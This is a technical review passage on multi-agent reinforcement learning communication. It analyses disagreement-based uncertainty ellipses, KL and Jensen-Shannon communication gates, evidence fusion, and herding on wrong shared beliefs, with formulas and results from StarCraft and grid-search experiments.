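The merged picture that Sur and colleagues draw for human readers shows an ellipse for each unit. The ellipse is centred on the average of the positions the agents predict, and its horizontal and vertical axes equal the standard deviations of those predictions. Sur and colleagues state that a small ellipse means high consensus and low uncertainty. High consensus follows from the definition, because the ellipse is small only when the predictions are close together, but low uncertainty is the further claim that the unit is probably near the centre.

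Sur and colleagues' example from 1o_10b_vs_1r fits this claim, since the ellipse around the Roach is small and the Roach is in the right place. They also suggest that agents could use the picture to find and explore areas of high uncertainty. That would help only if large ellipses mark the units whose positions are least certain.

An ellipse can hide the predictions of a well-informed minority. In the earlier example, ten uninformed Banelings outweigh the Overseer's correct prediction of 10, so the average is 19.1. The standard deviation of the predictions is 2.9, which places the Roach more than three standard deviations from the average. A display with all eleven predictions would at least show that one agent disagrees with the rest. The ellipse also hides diagonal patterns, because its axes are always horizontal and vertical. Predictions of (10, 10) and (14, 14) give the same ellipse as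 predictions of (10, 14) and (14, 10).

Even an ellipse of the right size would usually not contain the unit. If the errors were Gaussian with exactly these standard deviations, an ellipse extending one standard deviation from its centre in each direction would contain the unit only 39% of the time.

### Different observations and different networks

All the agents in Sur and colleagues' system share one set of network weights, so two agents with identical observations, messages and memories would make identical predictions, even in a situation that the network handles badly. The spread in their predictions comes from differences in those inputs, including errors in converting between the agents' frames, and does not measure uncertainty about the network itself.

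Researchers usually measure that doubt with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights and given the same input. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, explains that the networks tend to disagree where training data are sparse and agree in familiar situations. It also warns that an ensemble can miss uncertainty about things the agent cannot observe, such as vehicles hidden behind others.

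The two kinds of spread should therefore react to different problems:

| Situation | Spread between agents with one network | Spread between networks with one agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Overseer knows where the Roach is | Large | Possibly small |
| All agents have the same information, but the situation is unfamiliar | Small | Probably large |
| Nobody knows which end of a familiar corridor the Roach is at | Possibly small | Possibly small |

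In the corridor, training with squared error could lead all the uninformed agents to predict the midpoint between the two ends. Their ellipse would be tiny, although none of them can locate the Roach.

### The error of the average prediction

An exact identity shows what the spread can and cannot reveal. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the agents' predictions of one coordinate, $\bar x$ their average and $y$ the true value. Each agent's error has two parts:

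$$x_i-y=(\bar x-y)+(x_i-\bar x).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the agents gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-y)^2=(\bar x-y)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero, so the agents' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too.

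Suppose three agents predict 10, 12 and 14. Their average is 12 and their variance is $(4+0+4)/3\approx2.67$.

| True position | Average squared error of the agents | Squared error of their average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 66.67 | 64 | 2.67 |

The ellipse is the same in both cases because the variance does not depend on the true position. The average could be wrong by any amount and the variance would be the same.

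The identity also shows that disagreement can be useful. If two teams have equally accurate members on average, the team whose members disagree more has the more accurate average prediction. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses this to explain why combining forecasts from different AI models works well, and notes that a similar result holds for other measures of error.

Whether the spread is useful depends on how much of their error the agents share. Suppose each of $n$ agents makes a prediction containing the same error $b$, plus an independent error of its own with variance $\sigma^2$. On average, the variance of the predictions is $\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma^2$, while the squared error of their mean is $b^2+\sigma^2/n$. With eleven agents and $\sigma^2=1$, the variance is about 0.91 whatever the value of $b$. The squared error of the mean is only 0.09 when $b=0$, so the ellipse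 overstates the error, but it rises to 64.09 when $b=8$, and the ellipse is then far too small.

Spread could still indicate shared errors if both tend to grow in the same situations. For example, when an enemy has been out of sight for a long time, the agents' predictions may drift apart and their average may become less accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to be useful.

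### The missing test

Researchers could answer it with a trained team and the simulator:

1. Run the team in battles that were not part of its training, and record every agent's prediction for each unit at each step.
2. Calculate the spread of the predictions and the distance from their average to the unit's true position.
3. Sort the cases into groups by spread, and plot the typical error in each group against the spread.

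Weather forecasters use these plots for ensembles of forecasts. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) explains that the points lie on the diagonal if the spread has the right size and varies with the error. The curve is flat if the spread is right only on average and carries no information about individual cases.

The diagonal is based on the assumption that the truth behaves like one more prediction from the same group. The expected squared error of the average is then $\frac{n+1}{n}s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator. For predictions of 10, 12 and 14, $s^2=4$ and the typical error should be $\sqrt{\tfrac43\times4}\approx2.3$, so an error of 8 would be very unusual.

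Comparing only the average spread with the average error would not be enough. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that when the forecasts' overall variability differs from the weather's, reducing the spread can be the right correction even if it is already smaller than the error.

For the COP, the test should again treat hidden enemies separately and should also compare the ellipses with a simpler warning sign, such as how long ago any agent last saw the unit. If the simpler sign predicts errors equally well, the ellipses add little.

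No study appears to have run this test on agents that learned their own messages. Sur and colleagues report the error of the predicted positions and draw the ellipses but do not compare the two. In a related field, *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving* (2022) scored uncertainty estimates for vehicles that share sensor information to detect objects. Its estimates come from a single pass through the detection system, not from disagreement between the vehicles' final predictions.

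### Evidence from ensembles

In the closest test, Singh (2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*) examined an ensemble of five networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's designers use the networks' disagreement as a penalty in training, to keep the robot away from situations where the predictions are unreliable.

Over forecasts of 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect ranking). It ranked them better than the number of steps ahead did. But the spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% in a well-calibrated Gaussian forecast. Even one step ahead, only 16% were.

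The available records do not show which data the designers used to train this ensemble, so its training data may have included some of the test data. Singh therefore trained similar ensembles and held out each of the ten recorded episodes in turn. Again, disagreement ranked errors better than the step count did, and the spread was too small.

Two of the causes that Singh identified could also affect teams of agents. The five predictors share most of their network, so their predictions can differ only about what the shared part contains. Fully separate networks came 1.8 times closer to the right spread on held-out episodes, though their larger total size may explain part of the gain. Researchers who fitted several decoders to the COP agents' 64-number memory would face the same limit. Training separate teams would avoid it, but teams from different runs usually learn different codes, so one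 team's decoder would not work on another's messages.

The other cause is that the system feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own prediction instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Similarly, when agents repeatedly merge each other's summaries, their pictures may become more alike and their ellipses smaller without a matching gain in accuracy.

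Multiplying the spread by a fixed number would not solve the problem. Singh found that the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. A separate factor for each forecast length restored the 68% on the original ensemble, but large errors remained too common, and results on unseen episodes were mixed. A correction for the COP might similarly have to depend on how long a unit has been out of sight.

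Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, found much the same with ten separately trained networks that predict river flow in western Canada. They trained the networks on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022. The error was about twice the spread among the networks' predictions at ordinary flows, about four times the spread at the highest predicted flows, and 18 times the spread on days when a river's flow exceeded its maximum in the training period. Sorting the predictions by spread ranked the errors almost perfectly, but sorting them by predicted flow alone worked nearly as well.

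Gallant and Wilson point out that disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the networks share. In models that simulate users' answers to questions, *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58% of the variance in errors was common to the models. Disagreement was better at detecting errors in comparisons between populations than errors in levels, presumably because a shared error partly cancels in a comparison. If the same holds for a COP, the ellipses might be better at indicating errors in the distance between two enemies than errors in either enemy's position.

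These results suggest that ellipses could help an operator decide which units to check first, but not judge how far away a unit might be. Even using them to decide the order would need a separate test, because agents in a team differ in ways that networks in an ensemble do not.

### Disagreement between probability maps

When agents output probabilities instead of coordinates, as the maps in BAMS roughly do, researchers usually measure disagreement with a divergence. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to match messages with English phrases. From a belief $p$ to a belief $q$, it is

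$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It grows as $q$ gives less probability to what $p$ considers likely, and becomes infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ considers possible.

The order of the two beliefs matters. Suppose agent A believes that the Roach is in the north with probability 0.9 and in the south with probability 0.1, while B gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms,

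$$D_{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37,$$

$$D_{KL}(B\,\|\,A)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this asymmetry by comparing each belief with the average $\bar p$ of all of them. For $n$ agents it is

$$D_{JS}=\frac1n\sum_i D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i),$$

where $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The divergence is never infinite. *CUSP* (2026) gives its maximum as the logarithm of the number of agents or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller.

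Rearranging the formula shows that the entropy of the combined belief equals the agents' average entropy plus their disagreement. This has the same form as the error identity. The next table applies the formula to two agents that each give probabilities for north and south.

| Agent A | Agent B | Entropy of the combined belief | Average entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
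| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divergence is zero both when neither agent knows anything and when both are certain of the same thing. An operator could distinguish these cases by also looking at the entropy of the combined belief. But if both agents are certain that the Roach is in the north when it is actually in the south, every number in the row is still zero. Farr and colleagues therefore measure agreement and accuracy separately in their search simulations.

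*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), which studies AI agents that moderate online content, notes that disagreement can come from missing context, gaps in knowledge, random variation or different values, and that the divergence formula does not distinguish between these causes.

### Sending a message when beliefs differ

Disagreement can also tell agents when to communicate. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule. A small layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief over eight categories. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold:

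$$D_{KL}\big(b^i_{t-1}\,\|\,b^j_{t-1}\big)>\varepsilon .$$

The idea is that agents with similar beliefs have little to tell each other, whereas a predator that has found the prey has useful information for those that have not.

Kaman tested the rule in predator-prey with individual rewards, using five training runs per setting. The smaller grid had 5 agents and a 40-step limit, and the larger one had 10 agents and an 80-step limit.

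| Gate | 10×10, steps | 10×10, success | 20×20, steps | 20×20, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (IC3Net) | 27.22 | 88.6% | 75.31 | 31% |
| KL, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 27.67 | 86.4% | 75.49 | 28% |
| KL, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 27.26 | 84.7% | 74.21 | 35% |
| KL, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 28.13 | 87.4% | 73.84 | 42% |
| KL, $\varepsilon=1.0$ | 28.73 | 86.9% | 75.60 | 35% |

On the smaller grid, the learned gate did better than the KL gate at every threshold. On the larger grid, the KL gate with a threshold of 0.5 succeeded in 42% of episodes and the learned gate in 31%. This is modest evidence for the KL gate, because Kaman used these same results to choose the best of four thresholds, and success varied considerably between runs (standard deviations of 4 and 9 percentage points). The comparison team also needed far more steps than the 52.4 reported in IC3Net's original paper, a figure Kaman could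 not reproduce.

Kaman criticises the learned gate for opening and closing erratically during training. But by the paper's own measure, the communication rate varied slightly more with the KL gate at its best threshold (a standard deviation of 0.171) than with the learned gate (0.146).

The asymmetry of KL divergence matters at that threshold. If A believes (0.9, 0.1) and B believes (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37 from A to B and 0.51 from B to A. If $i$ is the sender, the uninformed agent B can send to A, but A cannot send to B. Jensen–Shannon divergence would be the same in both directions, although its threshold would have to be lower.

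It is also unclear whether the eight categories represent beliefs about the world. No loss ties them to the prey's position or anything else in the state. Kaman says the reward trains them through the policy, but in the architecture the paper describes, the policy uses the hidden state directly. The beliefs affect only the gate, which passes no gradient back. The layer that produces the beliefs would then keep its random initial weights, and the divergence would compare hidden states passed through that untrained layer. The divergence could still indicate that two agents have had different experiences.

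The paper also contradicts its own rule by stating that all agents communicate at the first step of an episode because their initial beliefs are identical and have zero divergence. Zero is below every threshold tested, so under the rule the gate should be closed.

In another task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the gate stayed open at every threshold. Average reward still ranged from −237.5 to −218.3, compared with −230.1 for IC3Net. A threshold that never closes the gate cannot affect the agents, so the differences in reward probably reflect variation between training runs.

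An agent needs its teammate's belief before it can decide whether to communicate. Using the belief from the previous step avoids a circular calculation, but the agent still has to receive that belief. Sending eight probabilities would take much less bandwidth than sending the 128-number hidden state, but the agents would have to send them even when the gate was closed. *DORA* (2026), a method for robot teams with unreliable connections, avoids this problem. Each robot compares its own information with its estimate of its teammate's information, based on their last exchange, and communicates when the two differ enough. The estimate may become outdated if the teammate discovers something on its own.

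Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, study teams of language models that debate a plan, and use disagreement to choose how many teammates each agent talks to. Each agent communicates with all the others while the spread of their positions is above a threshold, and with only two neighbours when it is below. In one simulation with five agents, the spread fell from 0.30 to 0.075 after one round with everyone and to 0.025 after two more rounds with neighbours.

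In their model, each round moves the agents closer together but leaves their average unchanged, so it cannot make the average more accurate. If agents at 10, 12 and 14 all move to 12 when the truth is 20, their variance falls from 2.67 to 0, but the squared error of their average remains 64. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas do not measure accuracy, since their agents are negotiating preferences about software design. For a COP, the agents' spread could be more informative before they exchange messages than after.

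### Uncertainty from evidence

T2MAC judges a message by how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. In this method, from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, a network gives each of an agent's $K$ actions a non-negative amount of evidence $e^k$. The agent's belief in each action and its overall uncertainty are

$$b^k=\frac{e^k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^K(e^k+1).$$

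With four actions and no evidence, $S=4$ and $u=1$. If the agent's evidence for attacking then rises to 12, $S=16$, its belief in attacking is 0.75 and its uncertainty is 0.25. This uncertainty is about what to do, not about where the units are, so an agent could be sure that it should retreat without knowing how many enemies are coming.

In T2MAC, each message carries evidence meant for a particular teammate. During training, T2MAC calculates how much each message lowers the receiver's uncertainty, and a selector network learns to send the messages that lower it enough. Sun, Zang and colleagues report that T2MAC improved performance on StarCraft maps by 37.2% over the same kind of team without communication, while using 56% of the possible messages. MASIA improved it by 30.2% and used all of them.

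The receiver merges evidence with Dempster's rule. For two sources, the combined uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{u_1u_2}{1-C},\qquad C=\sum_{k\neq k'}b_1^k\,b_2^{k'} ,$$

where $C$ measures how far their beliefs conflict. The rule removes the conflicting part and rescales the rest.

Suppose one source has a belief of 0.75 in attacking, another has 0.75 in retreating, and both have an uncertainty of 0.25. Then $C=0.5625$ and the combined uncertainty is $0.0625/0.4375\approx0.14$. The receiver now has equal beliefs of 0.43 in attacking and retreating, but its stated uncertainty has fallen. The formula never gives a combined uncertainty higher than that of either source, however strongly they disagree. T2MAC can therefore count a message as useful because it contradicts what the receiver already believes. To detect such conflicts, an observer would need $C$, which the rule calculates but does not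 keep. Sun, Zang and colleagues do not test whether agents with low uncertainty make better decisions.

### Giving less weight to agents that disagree

In *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), disagreement makes agents less likely to follow each other's advice. The method is designed for agents that train without a central learner or access to the full state. Each agent turns its observation into a vector, and contrastive training brings the agents' vectors close together so that they represent what the observations have in common. An agent can then ask its teammates what they would do in its place.

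The agent gives each adviser $t$ a score

$$E_t=-d_t\,H_t ,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between their two vectors and $H_t$ is the entropy of the adviser's action values for the agent's observation. A softmax turns the scores into weights. If two advisers have the same entropy of 1 but distances of 0.2 and 1, they get 69% and 31% of the weight. When the agent picks one of the actions its advisers rate lowest, it chooses again. The advisers' ratings also change its reward during training.

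Kaman's gate favors communication when agents' beliefs differ, while agents in CCKS are meant to distrust advice when their vectors differ. These approaches are compatible because a teammate elsewhere on the map may have useful information about the enemy but poor advice for the agent's own situation.

Multiplying distance by entropy gives the highest possible score to any adviser with zero entropy, however distant its vector, and to any adviser with an identical vector, however uncertain it is. CCKS reduces this problem by accepting advice only from teammates that have met the same observation before and are at least as certain as the agent asking.

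Zu and colleagues found that teams with CCKS learned faster and performed better on StarCraft and football tasks than teams using four other methods. On one StarCraft map, removing the shared vectors made the results slightly worse and less consistent. The researchers did not decode the vectors into a state or test whether advice from agents with distant vectors was more often wrong. Training brings the vectors together, so a small distance between them may partly reflect training rather than a similar situation.

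## When agents agree on a wrong picture

The agents' predictions can be close together however wrong they are, so only experiments can show how often teams agree on something wrong. Farr and colleagues studied this in a simulated search. Four agents start in the corners of a 50-by-50 grid and look for a target that does not move. Each agent sees the 5-by-5 patch around itself and always notices the target when it is in view. At every step, each agent moves one cell towards the cell it considers most likely to contain the target. The team succeeds if two, three or four agents, depending on the version, reach the target within 200 steps. One agent can inspect at most about 1,000 of the 2,500 cells in that time, so it matters whether the agents search different areas.

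The agents do not learn their messages. Each keeps an explicit probability for every cell, and Farr and colleagues designed four communication protocols by hand:

- **Silence:** agents send nothing.
- **Best guess:** at every step, each agent broadcasts its most likely cell and the entropy of its belief.
- **Belief:** at every step, each agent broadcasts its five most likely cells, their probabilities and its entropy.
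- **Gated belief:** agents send the same message as in the belief protocol, but only when their entropy has changed by at least 0.2 since their last message.

The researchers combined these protocols with three rates of message loss, three delays and the three requirements for success. This gave 108 conditions, with 1,000 episodes in each.

### How confidence grows without evidence

In both belief protocols, agent $i$ adds the probabilities it receives to its own and rescales the result:

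$$b_i'(c)\propto b_i(c)+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,m_j(c),\qquad w_j=\frac{1/H_j}{\sum_{k\neq i}1/H_k}.$$

Here $m_j(c)$ is the probability that agent $j$ reports for cell $c$, and $H_j$ is the entropy of its belief. No weight may exceed 0.8. A uniform belief over 2,500 cells has an entropy of about 7.8. If one sender has an entropy of 1 and the other two have 7.8, the first gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each.

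Farr and colleagues describe a feedback loop. An agent that is confident about a wrong cell gets most of the weight, so its teammates' beliefs move towards its own. The entropy of those beliefs falls, and at the next step the teammates repeat the same belief with more weight. Suppose one agent is almost certain of a wrong cell and a teammate has no idea where the target is. A message with a weight of 0.8 raises the teammate's probability for that cell from 0.0004 to 0.44. Repeating the message twice raises it to 0.69 and then 0.83, although the sender has learned nothing new.

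This does not explain how the first agent became confident, since no agent ever sees a false target. The merging rule can produce confidence by itself. The beliefs start almost uniform, with small random differences that break ties. Suppose all four agents hold the same belief and therefore list the same five cells. The weights sum to 1, so merging doubles the probability of each listed cell before rescaling and leaves the other cells unchanged. The five cells start with 0.2% of the total probability. They have about half of it after nine rounds and about 89% after twelve, even if no agent has looked at them. Seeing that a cell is empty lowers its probability, but an agent may need many steps to reach the cell. The geometric average does not have this fault.

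The researchers compare the process to an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which an agent's best choice does not depend on its own private information. In the standard example, people see only what others chose, so a person who copies the others reveals nothing new. The searching agents share beliefs, which contain more information than choices, but they do not record where those beliefs came from.

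### What the herding rate measures

The table shows the results when two agents had to reach the target.

| Protocol | Success | Herding rate | Messages per episode | Steps, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40.4% | – | 0 | 121.3 |
| Best guess | 38.8% | 96.3% | 1,856 | 82.1 |
| Belief | 63.9% | 99.0% | 1,537 | 86.4 |
| Gated belief | 73.4% | 6.2% | 19 | 93.7 |

The message counts for the first two communicating protocols are consistent with twelve messages per step, so a broadcast to three receivers probably counts as three messages. The gated protocol's 19 messages would then be about six broadcasts.

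Farr and colleagues define "malignant epistemic herding" as a team failing even though the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between its members' beliefs is below a threshold. The 99.0% herding rate must be a share of the 36.1% of episodes that failed, because the other 63.9% succeeded. Herding therefore occurred in about 36% of all episodes when agents sent beliefs at every step, and in less than 2% with the gate.

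The paper's appendix supports this reading. For a network without losses or delays, it gives herding rates of 0.358 and 0.016, which the caption describes as shares of failed episodes. But the ungated protocol's success rate was 0.642, and $0.642+0.358=1$, so these rates are shares of all episodes, and every failure of the ungated protocol counted as herding.

The gated result also depends on the divergence threshold, which is 0.2 in the paper's definition and 0.1 in the appendix. Without the gate, the choice hardly matters because divergence was usually below 0.01. With the gate, divergence at the end of an episode averaged 0.044, and 28.7% of episodes failed. Failed teams therefore averaged at most $0.044/0.287\approx0.15$, which they would reach only if successful teams had no divergence. This means at least a fifth of failed teams were below 0.2, but the appendix counts only about 6%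 of failed teams as herding. The reported rates therefore seem to use 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 would make the gated protocol look considerably worse.

### Wrong, ignorant or late

The definition does not ask whether the team believed anything false. A team can fail with low divergence in three ways:

| Failed team | Entropy of the beliefs | Probability of the target's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of a wrong cell | Near 0 | Near 0 |
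| Has found nothing | Up to 7.8 | About 0.0004 |
| Knows the target but runs out of time | Near 0 | Near 1 |

Farr and colleagues report that failed teams gave the target's cell an average probability below 0.001. This result fits both of the first two rows. The entropy of the beliefs would distinguish between the two, but the researchers do not report it for failed teams.

A simple calculation shows how ignorance can look like agreement. Suppose two agents have each ruled out a different fraction $f$ of the grid and consider the remaining cells equally likely. Their beliefs differ only about the cells that one of them has searched, and the divergence is

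$$D_{JS}=\frac{f}{1-f}\ln2 .$$

If each agent has searched a separate tenth of the grid, the divergence is 0.077, which is below both thresholds. If each has searched a separate 18%, it is 0.15, the same as the upper estimate for failed gated teams. Many of those teams may not have found anything. The researchers noticed a related problem in silent teams, whose average divergence fell from 0.41 on a 25-by-25 grid to 0.33 on a 100-by-100 grid. They attribute the fall to the agents' agreement about the many unvisited cells.

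Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the ungated failures. By the same reasoning as before, their average divergence was at most 0.017. Ignorant agents would diverge that much if each had separately searched only about 60 cells, and an agent leaving its corner sees that many within 20 steps. If agents rule out cells they have seen to be empty, these teams had probably concentrated their beliefs on the same few cells, as the doubling suggests.

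Some failed teams must also have assigned substantial probability to the target's true location. When all four agents had to reach the target, ungated teams ended with an average probability of 0.654 on the right cell, but only 61.6% succeeded. Even if every successful team assigned probability 1 to the right cell, the failed teams must have averaged at least $(0.654-0.616)/0.384\approx0.10$. This contradicts the reported figure of less than 0.001. About one failed team in ten could have identified the right cell but run out of time. The appendix counts all of these failures as herding.

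### Why the gate helped

Agreement can hurt a search even when the shared belief is good. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, calculated this for eight searchers and sixteen boxes, one of which contains a prize. Each searcher gets a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and can open one box. If all follow their own clues, the chance that somebody finds the prize is $1-0.8^8\approx0.83$. If they pool their clues and all open the box named by the most clues, the chance is 0.38. The shared choice is more likely to be right than any single clue, but the group opens only one box. If a coordinator uses the same pooled clues to send the searchers to the eight most likely boxes, the chance is 0.86.

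The gate may have helped the grid teams in the same way, by keeping agents apart until one had found something. When three agents were required, the gated teams' advantage was much larger on bigger grids. On a 25-by-25 grid, gated and ungated teams succeeded almost equally often (67.7% and 67.2%), although far fewer gated episodes counted as herding. On a 100-by-100 grid, gated teams succeeded in 58.2% of episodes and ungated teams in 45.1%. Farr and colleagues did not report how much of the grid each team searched, which would test this explanation more directly.

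Sending fewer messages is not enough. At the highest loss rate, a message had a 76% chance of being lost when all four agents were sending, yet ungated teams succeeded about as often as without losses (64.5% and 64.2%, with two agents required). The gate's threshold mattered too. With three agents required, a threshold of 0.05 cut the number of messages from 1,605 to 51, but success did not improve and 63% of failures still counted as herding. The researchers chose 0.2 because it gave the lowest herding rate among failures (8.9%), with 69.5% success. A threshold of 0.35 raised both the herding rate (19.0%) and success (75.5%).

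Entropy does not depend on where a belief puts the target. If an agent's belief changes from 90% north and 10% south to the reverse, its entropy stays the same and the gate stays closed. This rarely matters when the target stands still and agents start out ignorant, but it could be a common problem when the enemy moves. The KL gate in *When to Communicate* would detect such a change, but only while the teammates still believed the old position. Frequent communication may also make outdated beliefs last longer. Talamali, Saha and Marshall (2021), in *When less is more*, found that robot swarms adapted better to changes when the robots had a shorter communication range.

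Designers can also change what agents send. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that look for an object on a network of locations. Two agents that slightly favoured the same two locations grew more certain of them by exchanging beliefs, without new evidence. In another test, four agents started out convinced that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and saw nothing, but their teammates' messages outweighed what they saw.

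Both problems disappeared when agents sent only what their latest observation implied, without their earlier beliefs. Across all starting positions, though, Çatal and colleagues found that these teams located the object about as often as teams that shared full beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. Agreement on a wrong belief may therefore cause serious failures but occur too rarely in ordinary episodes to affect the average.

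### What carries over to learned messages

Farr and colleagues expect that messages trained for success would suppress herding without revealing how, but they did not test any such messages. The feedback loop can occur only if messages contain merged beliefs and receivers can't recognise their own information when it returns. The COP system from Sur and colleagues meets both conditions, because each agent's second vector summarises what it has heard. However, it has no rule that gives confident senders more weight, and training penalises the wrong pictures that result from a loop. The agents may therefore learn to resist such loops in familiar battles but fail to resist them in unfamiliar ones.

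Researchers could test this by replacing one agent's message at a single step with a message from another battle, then tracking the decoded positions in every agent's picture. The team is correcting itself if the false position fades, and herding if it spreads and remains after the true messages resume.

Some evidence that trained networks can agree on a wrong answer comes from language models that debate questions in text, a very different setting from learned communication. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents at first disagreed on 1,963 questions. After three rounds of debate, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%), so someone who saw only the final answers would have had no sign of the error.

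*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each group's answers with those the same agents give without communicating. It uses the difference to adjust how much to trust the group, which helped separate right answers from wrong ones on five benchmarks. For a COP, each agent could keep a second memory that receives no messages. If the pictures decoded from these memories differ widely while those from the normal memories agree, the agreement comes from communication. Because of the problem with empty inputs that Lowe and colleagues describe, the agents would have to practise without messages during training.

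### What an observer can check

An observer may not be able to tell from the agents' pictures alone whether a shared picture is right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through one shared representation. In that case, no statistic of the outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, and adding agents cannot remove the error. For example, if eleven pictures get the Roach's position only from one message by the Overseer, and that message is wrong, they look the same as they would if the Roach were there. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a record of where the information came from.

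The most useful thing to record is which agent saw the unit. SMAC's observations already list the units in sight, so each agent could attach those units' identities and the current time step to its learned vector. If no agent has seen an enemy, its position in the picture is a guess based on the initial state or on past battles, even if the ellipse is small.

The longer a unit goes unseen, the less precisely the agents can know where it is. If a Roach can move one cell per step and no agent has seen it for eight steps, it could be anywhere the terrain lets it reach in eight steps from its last known position. Eleven predictions within one cell of each other do not narrow that range. They show at most that the agents expect the same movement.

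The observer also needs to know whether the sightings are independent. Suppose two agents report that the Roach is in the north, north and south were equally likely beforehand, and each agent's own sightings are right 80% of the time. The probability that the reports are right is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)\approx94\%$ if they are independent, but still 80% if one agent copied the other. *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?* (2026) points out that the observer cannot tell from agreement alone which case applies. Agreement even raises the probability of copying, because copied reports always agree. If the observer at first considers the two cases equally likely, the probability of copying rises from 50% to about 60% when the reports agree, and the probability that they are right is about 86%.

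A label such as "Overseer, step 41" would settle the question, because ten Banelings whose pictures carry only that label would count as one sighting. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), another study of language models, similarly records whether a message cites evidence directly or inherits it through earlier messages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests having agents also record which connections they added themselves. In a COP, such a record would separate positions that an agent saw from positions that its network inferred.

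Labels can identify a repeated sighting, but they don't always make it possible to remove its effect from a merged estimate. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) analyses a case where no exact correction is possible. When agents send learned vectors, the labels also show only what information could have reached an agent, not what its network used.

Even two independent sightings can produce the same mistake if one faulty decoder interprets both. The observer can check the decoded position of a unit in view against the coordinates in the sighting agent's raw observation, but has no such observation for a hidden unit.

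## Effects of a decoded picture on the team's performance

Training agents to produce a readable picture might help them win by teaching them where things are, or hurt by making their networks represent details that don't affect the result. Both studies of the common operational picture (COP) measured win rates in StarCraft battles, including battles that start differently from those in training. The COP teams usually won more often than teams with other learned messages, but some simpler teams came close, and on one map a team without messages did better.

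### Unfamiliar starting positions

On 1o_10b_vs_1r, Yu and colleagues trained every team with the Overseer and the Roach together in one of the map's corners. They then tested three other arrangements:

- **Test 1:** the Overseer starts at a random point near the Roach's corner.
- **Test 2:** both start together anywhere on the map.
- **Test 3:** the Overseer starts in the middle, far from the Roach.

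The table shows the percentage of battles won out of 20,000 in each setting. NDQ, Wang and colleagues' method, trains messages for reward and keeps them as short as possible.

| Team | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 62.6 | 60.4 | 37.9 | 27.8 |
| NDQ | 88.9 | 68.5 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| TarMAC | 91.0 | 78.3 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| MASIA | 86.2 | 68.9 | 36.2 | 16.5 |
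| QMIX with teammates' raw observations | 94.8 | 73.8 | 35.2 | 43.2 |
| QMIX with the true state at every step | 96.6 | 94.2 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| COP | 98.0 | 95.6 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

In test 3, the NDQ team lost almost every battle, while the team without messages won 28%. A likely reason is that the Overseer always started beside the Roach in training, so it only needed to send its own position. In test 3, the same message would lead the Banelings to the middle of the map.

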